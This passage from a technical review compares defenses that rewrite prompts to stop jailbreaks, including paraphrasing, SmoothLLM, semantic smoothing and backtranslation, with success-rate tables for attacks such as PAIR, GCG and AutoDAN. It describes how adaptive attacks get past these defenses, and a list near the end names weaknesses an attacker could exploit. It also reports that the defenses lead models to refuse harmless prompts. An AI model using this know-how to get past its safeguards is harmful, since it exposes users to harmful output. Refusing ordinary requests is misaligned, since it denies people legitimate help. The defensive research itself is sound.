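| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 64% | 22% | 36% |

The static results don't support the simple argument that being readable protects a prompt from paraphrasing. On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut the success rate of PAIR's readable prompts almost as much as it cut GCG's in the same study.

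Some PAIR prompts likely fail after paraphrasing because the search stops at the first prompt that works, which may be one that only just works in that exact wording. A paraphrase is a new attempt that hasn't been selected for success. The paraphraser may also have refused to rewrite some prompts, or stated the harm more plainly in others. The published figures don't separate these causes.

In the adaptive test, PAIR used the target's replies to the paraphrased prompts to keep revising its attack until one succeeded. On Vicuna and Llama-2, PAIR did slightly better than with no defense, by two and five requests out of 50, but these differences could easily be chance. The safest reading is that paraphrasing gave these two models no measurable protection. It did help GPT-3.5, where successful attacks fell from 32 to 18, too large a drop to be chance.

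Adaptive PAIR can succeed with a prompt that fails under most paraphrases, because the attacker needs to get the harmful answer only once. If each try had only a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of 60 tries would succeed about 95% of the time.

Shi and colleagues' test on Gemini gives better evidence that one readable text can survive many paraphrases, although it involved prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Their TAP attack found a text with the paraphraser in place, and that text then worked in nearly all new conversations.

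The judge's errors may account for some of PAIR's measured success. Chao and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three experts and found that GPT-4 had counted 16% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks. If a search stops at such an error and a similar judge scores the final result, the failed attack is counted as a success. This would inflate the undefended and adaptive rates, which come from many tries, more than the static rate, which comes from one. The true gap between static and adaptive success rates may be somewhat smaller than the table shows.

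### A second adaptive test

Ji and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the same kind of defense, also with 50 requests and GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser. They also used GPT-3.5 to judge the replies.

| Target model | PAIR: no defense | PAIR: paraphrased | AutoDAN: no defense | AutoDAN: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 76% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama-2-7B | 16% | 10% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

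Paraphrasing lowered PAIR's success rate by only six to ten percentage points. Each drop is small enough to be chance, although all three are in the same direction. Paraphrasing had looked far more effective in the team's static tests, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 100% to 36% on Vicuna, from 86% to 30% on Llama-2 and from 92% to 56% on GPT-3.5.

PAIR's success rate without a defense also differed between the static and adaptive tests, most of all on Llama-2, where it was 86% in one and 16% in the other. The drop within each test is therefore more informative than a direct comparison of the success rates after paraphrasing.

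The two studies report different success rates for adaptive PAIR against Vicuna defended by paraphrasing, 96% in one and 70% in the other. On GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a clear benefit, while Ji and colleagues found a small one. But both found that paraphrasing protects much less against PAIR when the attack can query the defended system.

AutoDAN is harder to adapt because, like GCG, it needs the probability that the target's reply will open agreeably. An attacker who has the target's weights can get around this by averaging over a small sample of paraphrases, as in the attack described earlier. AutoDAN's 60% success rate on Vicuna in the adaptive test shows that such a search can succeed, although its drop from 90% is larger than any of PAIR's.

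### Why AutoDAN's static results vary so much

Both teams also tested paraphrasing on AutoDAN prompts made without the defense in view.

| Target model | Wang and colleagues: no defense / paraphrased | Ji and colleagues: no defense / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 96% / 70% | 100% / 50% |
| Llama-2 (13B and 7B) | 60% / 0% | 76% / 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% / 28% | 58% / 6% |

At least half of the attacks survived paraphrasing on Vicuna, but few or none did on Llama-2. Results for handwritten jailbreaks suggest why. Chao and colleagues tried ten of the most successful templates from a public collection. On average, the templates worked on 56% of requests to Vicuna-13B and on none to Llama-2-7B. The handwritten frame that AutoDAN starts from is therefore often enough on Vicuna, and it still works after paraphrasing. On Llama-2 the frame alone fails, so AutoDAN's success probably depends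 on the particular words its search found, which a paraphraser replaces.

The conflicting results on GPT-3.5 may be due to different model versions. Wang and colleagues attacked an earlier version because AutoDAN was less effective on the one Ji and colleagues used.

Paraphrasing can even make some handwritten jailbreaks more effective. Wang and colleagues put ten fixed templates in front of harmful requests to Vicuna-13B, and one template succeeded more often with the paraphraser than without it.

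PAP also held up well. Wang and colleagues paraphrased prompts released by PAP's creators and sent them to GPT-3.5. The ASR fell only from 92% to 62%, although nobody had adapted the prompts to the defense. However, the scoring was much looser than in their other tests. The judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and they counted anything above 1 as a jailbreak, whereas PAP's creators required a 5. Some of the 62% may therefore be only slightly harmful replies, and the figure can't be compared directly with those for PAIR.

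### Readable attacks that depend on style

Some readable jailbreaks don't work mainly through their meaning. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ObscurePrompt, an attack based on the idea that safety training covers unusual language poorly. It combines a harmful request with four common jailbreak instructions, such as a demand not to apologize, and has GPT-4 make the whole text more obscure, which fills it with rare and archaic words. The attack makes several versions for each request and succeeds if any of them works.

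The researchers then had ChatGPT or GPT-4 paraphrase the prompts.

| Target model | No defense | Paraphrased by ChatGPT | Paraphrased by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 69% | 74% |
| Llama-2-7B | 84% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama-2-70B | 75% | 24% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 52% | 15% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B (2024) | 22% | 27% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 29% | 30% | 18% |

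Paraphrasing with ChatGPT sharply reduced the attack success rate on five of the seven models. It made no real difference on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, which had already resisted the attack best. Huang and colleagues attribute the drops to the paraphrases' plainer language, which removes the obscurity the attack relies on.

The paper reports two different instructions for the paraphraser. Its description of the defense test gives an ordinary request to paraphrase, but its list of experimental settings gives a request for more obscure text. The researchers' explanation makes sense only if they used the ordinary request.

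The researchers used a keyword list to judge the replies, and a paraphrase that names a crime can make such a list miss a harmful answer. They checked the list's results against human judgments on about 500 replies from four experiments, and the two matched about 96% of the time, so this error is probably too small to explain the large drops.

ObscurePrompt is the clearest exception to the argument about meaning. Huang and colleagues found, by comparing embeddings and asking three experts, that the obscure requests meant much the same as the originals. A paraphraser could therefore weaken the attack by replacing the unusual style with a normal one, even while preserving the meaning of the request.

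The attack relied on its four instructions as well as its style. In Llama-2-7B's internal representations, obscure wording alone left most harmful requests close to other harmful requests. Adding the four instructions moved them much further away. A faithful paraphrase keeps those instructions, which may be why the attack still succeeded on about 70% of requests to Vicuna.

### Meaning inside a nonsense suffix

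GCG suffixes, by contrast, look like nonsense but can carry some meaning. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase GCG prompts, most became readable instructions, and people could often match these instructions to the target model's replies.

Other rewrites recovered some of this meaning too. People made the right match 62% of the time when Vicuna had only corrected the spelling and 68% when it had summarized the prompt, compared with 74% for paraphrases. GPT-3.5 also rated the prompts' coherence from 1 to 5. Prompts with GCG suffixes averaged 2.1, their paraphrases averaged 3.5, and requests with no suffix averaged 4.4.

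The recovered instructions resemble strategies researchers had already found in readable jailbreaks, including role-play and requests for an answer in code. GCG may therefore find some of the same methods as human attackers, in a form that people can't read. But an instruction to write in a cheerful tone gives the target model much less reason to comply than a story in which the crime is legal.

Readability is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will survive paraphrasing. In Xiu and colleagues' test, COLD-Attack's fluent suffixes mostly failed after paraphrasing, while the short phrases from the team's own attack nearly always survived. A defender can test a paraphraser against a particular attack by paraphrasing each prompt many times and measuring how often the target model answers. An attack that works in only one wording will mostly fail this test, but the defender also has to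 test attacks that search with the paraphraser switched on, as PAIR did.

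## Do summarizing, voting over rewrites or inferring the request do better?

Summarizing a prompt or inferring the user's request from the model's answer protects the model better than paraphrasing the prompt. Voting over several rewrites adds little by itself. When the PAIR attack could query the defended system, the best versions of these designs still let 34% to 44% of harmful requests through on Vicuna-13B. Their designers didn't test them against an attacker who exploits how they work.

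### How a vote changes the odds

Voting defenses follow the pattern of SmoothLLM, a 2023 defense that changes random characters, usually 10% of them, in several copies of the prompt. The target model answers every copy, and the system refuses unless most of the answers comply. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that SmoothLLM held GCG's success rate below 1%. It also cut PAIR's success rate by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it was designed to counter suffix attacks.

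Let c be the chance that the target complies with one altered copy of a given prompt. With N copies, the prompt wins the vote with probability

V(c) = Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) cᵏ (1 − c)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. A tie counts as a refusal.

| Chance per copy | Vote of 3 copies | Vote of 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 22% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
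| 70% | 78% | 85% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.8% |

Voting over several rewrites stops prompts that work on only a few of them and lets through those that work on most. If an attacker sends 60 prompts that each have a 10% chance of working on any given rewrite, at least one will almost certainly succeed against a single rewrite. The chance falls to 82% against a vote of three and about 1% against a vote of ten.

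The number of copies may help explain why tests of SmoothLLM produced different results. Wang and colleagues used three copies, and adaptive PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-13B, compared with 24% for static PAIR. Ji and colleagues used ten, and adaptive PAIR succeeded on 48% to 62%, depending on the kind of character change. The studies also used different judges and PAIR settings, so the number of copies is probably not the whole explanation.

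SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that the attack suffix is k-unstable, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) defines as the jailbreak failing whenever at least k of the suffix's characters differ from the original. This is plausible for gibberish. But a story in which crime is legal keeps its meaning with a tenth of its letters scrambled, so there may be no small k for a semantic attack, in which case the guarantee provides nothing.

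### Semantic smoothing

Ji and colleagues replaced the random characters with rewrites that are meant to keep the meaning. Their defense, semantic smoothing, chooses from seven:

- correct the spelling and grammar
- put the verbs in the past tense
- replace nouns and verbs with synonyms
- translate the prompt into French and ask for an answer in English
- summarize it
- paraphrase it
- reorganize it under headings

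The system draws N rewriting operations T₁ to T_N, ten in these experiments, and applies each to the prompt x. The target M answers every rewrite, and a judge J labels each answer +1 if it complies and −1 if it refuses:

yᵢ = M(Tᵢ(x)), z = majority of J(y₁), …, J(y_N).

The user receives one answer, drawn at random from those whose label matches z. The target model also rewrites the prompt, using a different instruction for each operation, so the defense needs no separate paraphraser.

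The simplest version draws all seven operations with equal probability. The better one trains a small network, called the policy, to choose operations for each prompt. It consists of a pre-trained sentence encoder with one added layer, and its parameters θ maximize

E_attacks[−J(M(T(x)))] + E_ordinary[C(M(T(x)))], with T drawn from π_θ(x).

The policy π_θ receives a reward when the target refuses an attack or correctly answers an ordinary prompt (C is +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise). Ji and colleagues trained it on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 ordinary instructions, and used none of these in the tests. The policy learned to summarize or reorganize prompts that resemble attacks, and mostly to correct the spelling or change the tense of the rest.

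The table gives success rates on Vicuna-13B for 50 requests. Every row except the first uses ten copies and a vote.

| Rewrite | PAIR: static / adaptive | AutoDAN: static / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% / 76% | 100% / 90% |
| Spelling correction | 52% / 68% | 50% / 84% |
| Translation into French | 46% / 72% | 48% / 74% |
| Paraphrase | 40% / 64% | 52% / 66% |
| Reorganization | 34% / 44% | 36% / 54% |
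| Summary | 28% / 38% | 28% / 46% |
| Random mix of all seven | 44% / 58% | 44% / 68% |
| Learned policy | 20% / 34% | 26% / 42% |

The undefended rates differ between the static and adaptive tests, so comparing 20% with 34% shows only roughly how much adaptation helps the attack. In the adaptive test, the learned policy cut PAIR's success by a little more than half. It did better on the other two targets, lowering adaptive PAIR from 52% to 20% on GPT-3.5 and from 16% to 2% on Llama-2-7B.

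The choice of rewrite matters more than the vote. GPT-3.5 allows a fair comparison because the same model does the rewriting with and without voting. Adaptive PAIR succeeded on 42% of requests with one paraphrase and 38% with a vote over ten, a difference of two requests. Presumably, many of PAIR's successful prompts still work after most paraphrases, so a vote over several usually gives the same result as one.

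The policy barely improves on always summarizing. PAIR succeeds on 34% of requests against the policy and 38% against summarizing, again a difference of two requests. The policy helps mainly on ordinary prompts, which it usually leaves almost unchanged.

### Why summarizing works better than paraphrasing

Under adaptive PAIR, summarizing let through 38% of requests on Vicuna, while paraphrasing let through 64%. With 50 requests each, that gap is unlikely to be chance. Summarizing also let through fewer requests than paraphrasing on Llama-2 (0% vs. 8%) and GPT-3.5 (26% vs. 38%).

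Unlike a paraphraser, which tries to restate everything, a summarizer has to leave something out. In most semantic attacks the frame is longer than the request, so there is a good chance the summary will drop part of the frame. The summary of the mail fraud prompt, for example, lost the claim that crime was legal. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, the attack cast Vicuna as a detective and asked how someone might have poisoned the victim. The summary dropped the role and kept the question, and Vicuna refused to answer, although it had answered when given its own paraphrase of the prompt. A single example is weak evidence, and Vicuna also refused GPT-3.5's paraphrase of the same prompt.

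Summaries don't always remove what makes an attack work. The mail fraud summary kept the instruction for the target to begin its reply with "Sure". An attacker can also tie the frame to the request so closely that no sensible summary would omit the frame, and PAIR's search favors such prompts because they are the ones that get answers.

Translating prompts into French gave Vicuna no measurable protection from adaptive PAIR, which succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 76% against the undefended model. This is only indirect evidence about round-trip translation, in which a model translates the prompt into another language and back before the target reads it. Vicuna read the French text itself and may refuse less reliably in French than in English, a problem round-trip translation would avoid. But a good translator preserves the story and the role-play as well as the request, so there is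 little reason to expect round-trip translation to outperform ordinary paraphrasing against semantic attacks.

### How much of the benefit comes from rewriting?

Spelling correction can serve as a kind of placebo because PAIR's prompts rarely contain errors. In the examples that Ji and colleagues printed, the correction changed nothing. Yet it cut static PAIR's success rate from 100% to 52% on Vicuna, from 86% to 60% on Llama-2 and from 92% to 62% on GPT-3.5.

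The selection effect described earlier is a much more likely cause of these drops than rewording, since any defense that makes the target answer again gives it another chance to refuse. On Vicuna, paraphrasing lowered static PAIR's success rate by only 12 points more than spelling correction did. Summarizing's 24-point advantage is more convincing. Under adaptive attack, where PAIR can discard prompts that fail on the second attempt, its success rate against spelling correction was 68%.

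In an independent audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 readable jailbreaks that weren't selected in this way. Most came from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. They tested these on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Without a defense, four models refused all 100 prompts, Phi-4 answered 24%, and Granite 4.1 answered 56%.

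Semantic smoothing with seven rewrites raised the attack success rate on the two weaker models, to 32% for Phi-4 and 62.5% for Granite. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate to 38% but lowered Granite's to 49%. Averaged over all six models, the rate was 13.3% without a defense, 16.0% with semantic smoothing and 15.2% with SmoothLLM.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that defenses sometimes make models less safe. The increases under semantic smoothing are small enough to be due to chance. SmoothLLM's effect on Phi-4 is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and some large differences will occur by chance in a set that size. The results are better evidence that these defenses gave no protection than that they did harm. The attacks were also static, so an attacker who searched for prompts against the defended models could do better, including on the four models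 that refused everything.

### Inferring the request from the answer

The rewriters described so far all take the attacker's text as input. In Wang and colleagues' backtranslation, a second model instead infers the request from the target model's answer. Despite its name, the method does not involve translating between languages.

1. The target model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the user receives a fixed refusal message.
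2. If it complies, the second model infers a request from the answer. Its instructions tell it to give the most harmful possibility if there are several.
3. The system checks that the inferred request fits the answer. If the fit is poor, the user receives the original answer.
4. If the fit is good, the target answers the inferred request. If it refuses, the user receives the fixed refusal, and otherwise the original answer.

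For the robbery prompt that had survived paraphrasing, the second model inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target." That version had neither the role nor the required opening, and GPT-3.5 refused. The design works because the answer to a disguised request usually reveals what was being asked for.

The check in step 3 measures how probable the answer O would be as a reply to the inferred request S′:

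ℓ = (1/n) Σᵢ log p_M(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Here Oᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and n is 150. If ℓ falls below −2.0, or a typical probability of about 14% per token, the system ignores the inferred request. This check is meant to avoid refusing an innocent user because of a bad guess. The researchers used it only on Vicuna and Llama-2 because they had no access to GPT-3.5's token probabilities.

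| Target model (all from 2023) | PAIR, no defense | Backtranslation, static PAIR | Backtranslation, adaptive PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 6% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 36% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

Backtranslation's gain over plain paraphrasing is largest on Vicuna, where adaptive PAIR succeeded on 96% of requests despite the paraphraser. On GPT-3.5, backtranslation lowers the attack's success rate from 36% to 24%, a difference of only six requests out of 50. Most static AutoDAN prompts survived paraphrasing on Vicuna, but only 4% succeeded against backtranslation.

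Reading the answer isn't enough by itself. The researchers also had the target rate the harmfulness of its own answer and refuse if the rating was high. Adaptive PAIR beat that check on 94% of requests to Vicuna. Vicuna was poor at giving ratings, but it already had some training in refusing openly harmful requests.

A much simpler defense, putting a single example of a refused request in the prompt, did as well as backtranslation on GPT-3.5. Adaptive PAIR succeeded 20% of the time against it, compared with 24% against backtranslation. On Vicuna, PAIR still succeeded 88% of the time against the same defense.

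Like paraphrasing, backtranslation can't protect a target that answers the plain request. Which model infers the request seems to matter less. With Vicuna as the target, static PAIR succeeded between 6% and 8% of the time whether GPT-3.5, Llama-2 or Vicuna inferred the request.

Semantic smoothing and backtranslation reduce adaptive PAIR's success rate by similar proportions. With either defense, the attack succeeds a little under half as often as it does without one on Vicuna-13B, and about 38% as often on GPT-3.5. The two studies used different judges and had different success rates without a defense, so their results don't show which defense is stronger.

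### Damaging the prompt before rewriting it

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combined SmoothLLM with semantic smoothing. Their defense changes random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of Ji and colleagues' seven rewrites. The changes are meant to break the attack, and the repair is meant to give the target model normal text. The target answers the original prompt only if it complies with most of the rewritten copies.

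The table shows the success rates of adaptive PAIR. Both semantic smoothing and the new defense use a learned policy.

| Target model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Damage and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (2023) | 98% | 60% | 28% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 12% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 32% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 56% | 40% | 22% | 16% |

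These results, from a team that designed neither defense, support Ji and colleagues' finding that semantic smoothing is stronger than SmoothLLM. The added damage improves on semantic smoothing for every target, but by six points at most.

The word "guaranteed" refers to a theorem about voting. If α is the chance that the target refuses a single altered copy, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

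α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and a 95% chance of refusal, the theorem requires α to be at least 89%, though the exact binomial calculation requires only about 70%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that α is high enough for a particular attack. Lin and colleagues assume that α rises steadily as the defense damages more of the prompt, but an adaptive attacker looks for prompts where this isn't true. PAIR found them for 22% of requests on Vicuna.

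### How strong were the adaptive attacks?

In tests by both Wang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, PAIR used a 2023 model to write its attacks. Backtranslation also gave PAIR little feedback. To avoid helping attackers, it returns the same refusal message whether the target refuses the original prompt or answers it and then refuses the inferred request.

Some of the adaptive results are clearly too low, since an attacker could send the static prompts instead. On Llama-2, semantic smoothing let through 24% of static PAIR prompts but only 2% of adaptive ones, and on GPT-3.5 it let through 28% of static prompts and 20% of adaptive ones. In Lin and colleagues' study, adapting PAIR to a defense never raised its success rate by more than eight points, far less than the 38 points it gained on Vicuna against backtranslation.

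The published tests also didn't run GCG through semantic smoothing or backtranslation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap for GCG and AutoDAN. Lin and colleagues say attackers can adapt only black-box methods to their defense because it isn't differentiable, but the averaging attack described earlier needs no gradient through the rewriter. Ji and colleagues did run AutoDAN against the defended system, and on Vicuna it succeeded more often than PAIR.

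*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a version of GCG that was adapted to SmoothLLM but did no better than static suffixes. Voting does increase the computation such searches need. With the six copies in Xiu and colleagues' setup, the target has to generate six answers for each candidate instead of one. Adaptive PAIR did well against SmoothLLM, so the failure of adapted GCG suggests that gibberish is the wrong kind of attack to use, not that the defense is secure.

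An attacker who studied the designs would have several weaknesses to try:

- **The learned policy.** It leaves prompts that look ordinary almost unchanged. An attack that resembles an ordinary instruction would mostly face spelling correction and changes of tense, which let through 68% and 62% of requests under adaptive PAIR on Vicuna.
- **The returned refusal.** Semantic smoothing returns one of the target's own answers even when the vote is to refuse. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal, the user may receive it. A fixed refusal message would prevent this.
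- **The likelihood check.** Backtranslation releases the original answer when the inferred request fits it poorly. An attacker could therefore aim for answers that mislead the second model. Removing the check made no difference against static PAIR on Vicuna, but that attack wasn't trying to exploit it.
- **Disguised answers.** Wang and colleagues note that the second model may not understand an answer written in a cipher, so it may miss the harmful request.

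In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defenses with strong adaptive attacks, most at success rates above 90%. But none of these defenses rewrites the prompt before the target model answers it.

A stronger attack than PAIR can get past the defense even without adapting to it. Lin and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo, a 2024 attack that combines different jailbreak strategies, using prompts made against undefended models. Against semantic smoothing with a learned policy, it succeeded on 44% of requests to Vicuna-7B, 46% to Qwen2.5-7B and 38% to GPT-3.5, compared with 28%, 16% and 22% for adaptive PAIR. Damaging the prompts before smoothing lowered AutoDAN-Turbo's rates only to 38%, 38% and 31%.

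## What do these defenses cost on ordinary requests?

Paraphrasing every prompt makes a model's answers to ordinary requests worse, but how much worse depends heavily on the test. The loss is only 2% to 3% in one broad rating of answer quality. When requests set exact requirements, such as a word limit, models meet them about a third less often after paraphrasing. Some stronger defenses do less harm but need around 30 model calls per prompt. Rewriting only suspicious-looking prompts avoids most of the loss, but it usually leaves readable jailbreaks unchanged.

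### Losses on standard tests

Jain and colleagues report that paraphrasing the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval lowered performance by 10% for Vicuna-7B and 15% for Guanaco-7B. Their wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or shares of the original win rate. Vicuna won about 54% of comparisons without a defense, so its win rate would have fallen to about 44% in the first case and 49% in the second.

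They expected retokenization to do less harm. With 40% BPE-dropout, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%, relative drops of 12% and 8%. If the paraphrasing figures are also relative, retokenization harmed Vicuna slightly more than paraphrasing did, while stopping far fewer attacks.

Ji and colleagues tested the defenses on 200 AlpacaEval prompts and a second benchmark of 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check. In the table, the first number is the AlpacaEval win rate and the second is the share of answers that met the requirements. Every defense except the single paraphrase uses ten altered copies of the prompt and a vote.

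| Defense | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 46.8% | 90.4% / 44.7% | 92.7% / 60.8% |
| One paraphrase | 72.2% / 29.8% | 80.4% / 29.2% | 81.3% / 40.7% |
| Paraphrases | 76.0% / 40.7% | 75.9% / 28.2% | 85.9% / 50.4% |
| Summaries | 63.1% / 29.1% | 73.7% / 25.7% | 83.4% / 42.5% |
| SmoothLLM, inserted characters | 73.1% / 23.6% | 79.5% / 23.1% | 84.7% / 44.7% |
| Learned policy | 84.4% / 44.2% | 81.9% / 31.1% | 90.3% / 58.7% |

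A single paraphrase lowered scores by 10 to 15 points on AlpacaEval and by 15 to 20 points on the exact requirements. Of the seven kinds of rewrite, summarizing the prompt and reorganizing it under headings protected Vicuna best against PAIR, but they also lowered its win rate the most, to 63.1% and 60.1% respectively.

The learned policy mostly avoids this conflict by selecting small changes for ordinary prompts. Its losses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are small enough to be due to chance. On Llama-2, its score on exact requirements still fell by about 14 points, even though its 50 ordinary training prompts came from the same benchmark, which should have helped it.

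Wang and colleagues found much smaller losses on MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary prompts. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10.

| Defense | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 7.36 | 6.80 |
| Paraphrasing | 8.43 | 7.23 | 6.69 |
| Backtranslation | 8.60 | 7.26 | 6.34 |
| SmoothLLM, three copies | 7.35 | 5.81 | 5.89 |

Much of the disagreement about how paraphrasing affects ordinary requests probably comes from differences in the tests. An answer that ignores a word limit can still be rated well for being clear and sensible, but it fails a test that checks only the word limit. A company whose users mostly chat would therefore lose less from paraphrasing than one whose software depends on answers in an exact format.

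Backtranslation either returns the target's original answer or refuses, so apart from random variation between runs, the whole drop in its ratings must come from refusing prompts it should have answered. If GPT-4 gives a refusal the lowest rating, Vicuna's drop from 6.80 to 6.34 corresponds to wrongly refusing about 8% of the prompts.

These refusals happen when the second model guesses the user's request badly. When the defense didn't check that the guess fit the answer, Vicuna scored 6.11, which by the same estimate means it wrongly refused about 12% of requests. A stricter check raised the score only from 6.34 to 6.40, and it also raised static PAIR's success rate from 6% to 10%.

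### What goes wrong in a paraphrase

Summarizing a request can easily drop small requirements. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a review of the film *The Social Network*, entirely in English and in lower case. The summary kept the lower-case requirement but dropped the English one. That made little difference here, but it would matter to someone who writes in Spanish and wants an English answer.

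Another rewrite put the verbs in the past tense, changing "Write" to "Wrote", so the text no longer reads as an instruction. Vicuna's win rate with this rewrite was still 79.9%, so the model seems to have handled such changes.

Paraphrasing is more likely to disrupt requests about a particular piece of text. If a user asks for corrections to "She don't like apples", the paraphraser may fix the grammar itself, leaving nothing for the target model to correct. With code, it may rename a variable that the user's other files rely on, or replace the code with a description. Retokenization avoids these problems because it keeps the spelling intact, although the model may still misread the broken-up words.

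Some prompts rely on in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from worked examples. A prompt might contain three product reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" and a fourth for the model to label. A paraphraser might blend the examples into a paragraph or change the labels, which would obscure the pattern. Jain and colleagues suspect that their defense would harm such prompts more than others, but they didn't measure this.

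They noticed that ChatGPT occasionally answered a prompt instead of paraphrasing it. The target model then received the answer as if the user had written it, and Vicuna replied by thanking the user for the information. They think this accounts for part of the drop on AlpacaEval.

Their 100-token limit on paraphrases may account for more of it. The limit allows roughly 75 English words, so a user who pasted in a 500-word letter would lose most of the letter. A higher limit solves that problem, but the paraphraser then has to rewrite the whole letter.

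### Do newer models lose less?

*SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, tested paraphrasing on Qwen3.5-4B and the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B, both running inside an agent that could use tools. The 250 harmless prompts came from XSTest, which checks whether models refuse questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. GPT-5-mini scored the answers, and the utility score is the average of the three scores above it.

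| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B: no defense / paraphrased | Llama-3.1-8B: no defense / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 95.5% / 87.5% | 94.9% / 72.7% |
| Quality | 67.3% / 28.5% | 67.9% / 35.7% |
| Helpfulness | 66.5% / 29.0% | 65.2% / 32.3% |
| Utility score | 76.4% / 48.3% | 76.0% / 47.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 2.4% / 18.8% | 8.0% / 33.2% |

Paraphrasing cut both models' utility scores by more than a third, so it doesn't seem to do less damage on the newer targets. The loss on typical requests is probably smaller, because a slight change of wording can make an XSTest question sound much more harmful than it is.

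The extra refusals explain only part of the drop in scores. If every newly refused prompt had previously earned an average score and now earned zero, refusals would account for about 13 of the 28 points that Qwen lost and 21 of Llama's 29. The rest must come from worse answers. Qwen's answers to paraphrased prompts stayed mostly on topic, but their scores for quality and helpfulness fell by more than half.

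Paraphrasing also made the models answer more of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts. The share they answered rose from 3.7% to 10.4% on Qwen and from 2.5% to 6.5% on Llama. Both kinds of error increased, so the paraphrases apparently made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

In the same study, the defense lowered the average success rate of nine attacks on Llama from 34% to 0.7%. But a system that refuses a third of harmless questions is likely to refuse many attacks for the same reason. Self-Reminder, a defense that only adds safety instructions to the prompt, held the average to 6.4% with almost no loss of utility, although Llama refused 22% of the harmless prompts.

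The tests of random token splits described earlier suggest that retokenization costs Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B roughly a tenth of their normal performance.

No published test seems to measure how paraphrasers of different strength affect ordinary requests to the same target model. In the closest comparison, which is indirect, Vicuna-13B did better on both of Ji and colleagues' benchmarks when it paraphrased its own prompts than when GPT-3.5 paraphrased them, but Vicuna's version also had the benefit of ten copies and a vote.

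A stronger paraphraser should be less likely to answer the prompt by mistake instead of rewriting it. It could also follow an instruction to copy code and quotations exactly, but an attacker could then get an adversarial suffix through unchanged by putting it inside quotation marks. A more faithful paraphraser also preserves more of a readable jailbreak, so a company can't judge an improvement to the paraphraser by answer quality alone.

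### Extra calls, delay and tokens

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a separate survey of jailbreak defenses, that methods that avoid retraining the model often add overhead to every use instead. The table shows how many model calls one ordinary prompt requires and whether the user can start reading while the model is still writing, as most chat services allow.

| Defense | Model calls | Can the user read along? |
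|---|---|---|
| Retokenization | 1 | Yes |
| Paraphrasing | 2 | Yes, after the paraphrase is finished |
| Backtranslation | 3, plus the check of the guess | No |
| SmoothLLM with N copies | N | No |
| Semantic smoothing with N copies | about 3N (rewrite, answer and judge each copy) | No |

Semantic smoothing needs about 30 calls with the ten copies that Ji and colleagues used, and they acknowledge that the extra computation is a drawback. A provider can shorten the wait by processing the copies in parallel, but it still has to pay for all of them.

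Retokenization adds no model calls but makes the prompt longer. If each word is normally one token, 40% dropout splits at least 40% of the words into two or more tokens, so the prompt grows by at least 40%. This leaves less of the model's context for other text.

Wang and colleagues timed the defenses with Vicuna-13B on a single GPU. An ordinary prompt took 41.6 seconds without a defense, 45.4 seconds with paraphrasing by GPT-3.5, and 128.1 seconds with SmoothLLM using only three copies of the prompt. Backtranslation took 86.9 seconds. Stopping the target model's second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognize a refusal, cut this to 49.9 seconds and raised the success rate of static GCG attacks only from 2% to 4%.

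Paraphrasing was faster than using no defense on prompts with GCG suffixes (31.7 seconds versus 53.8). The target model refused most of the paraphrased prompts, and refusals are shorter than harmful answers.

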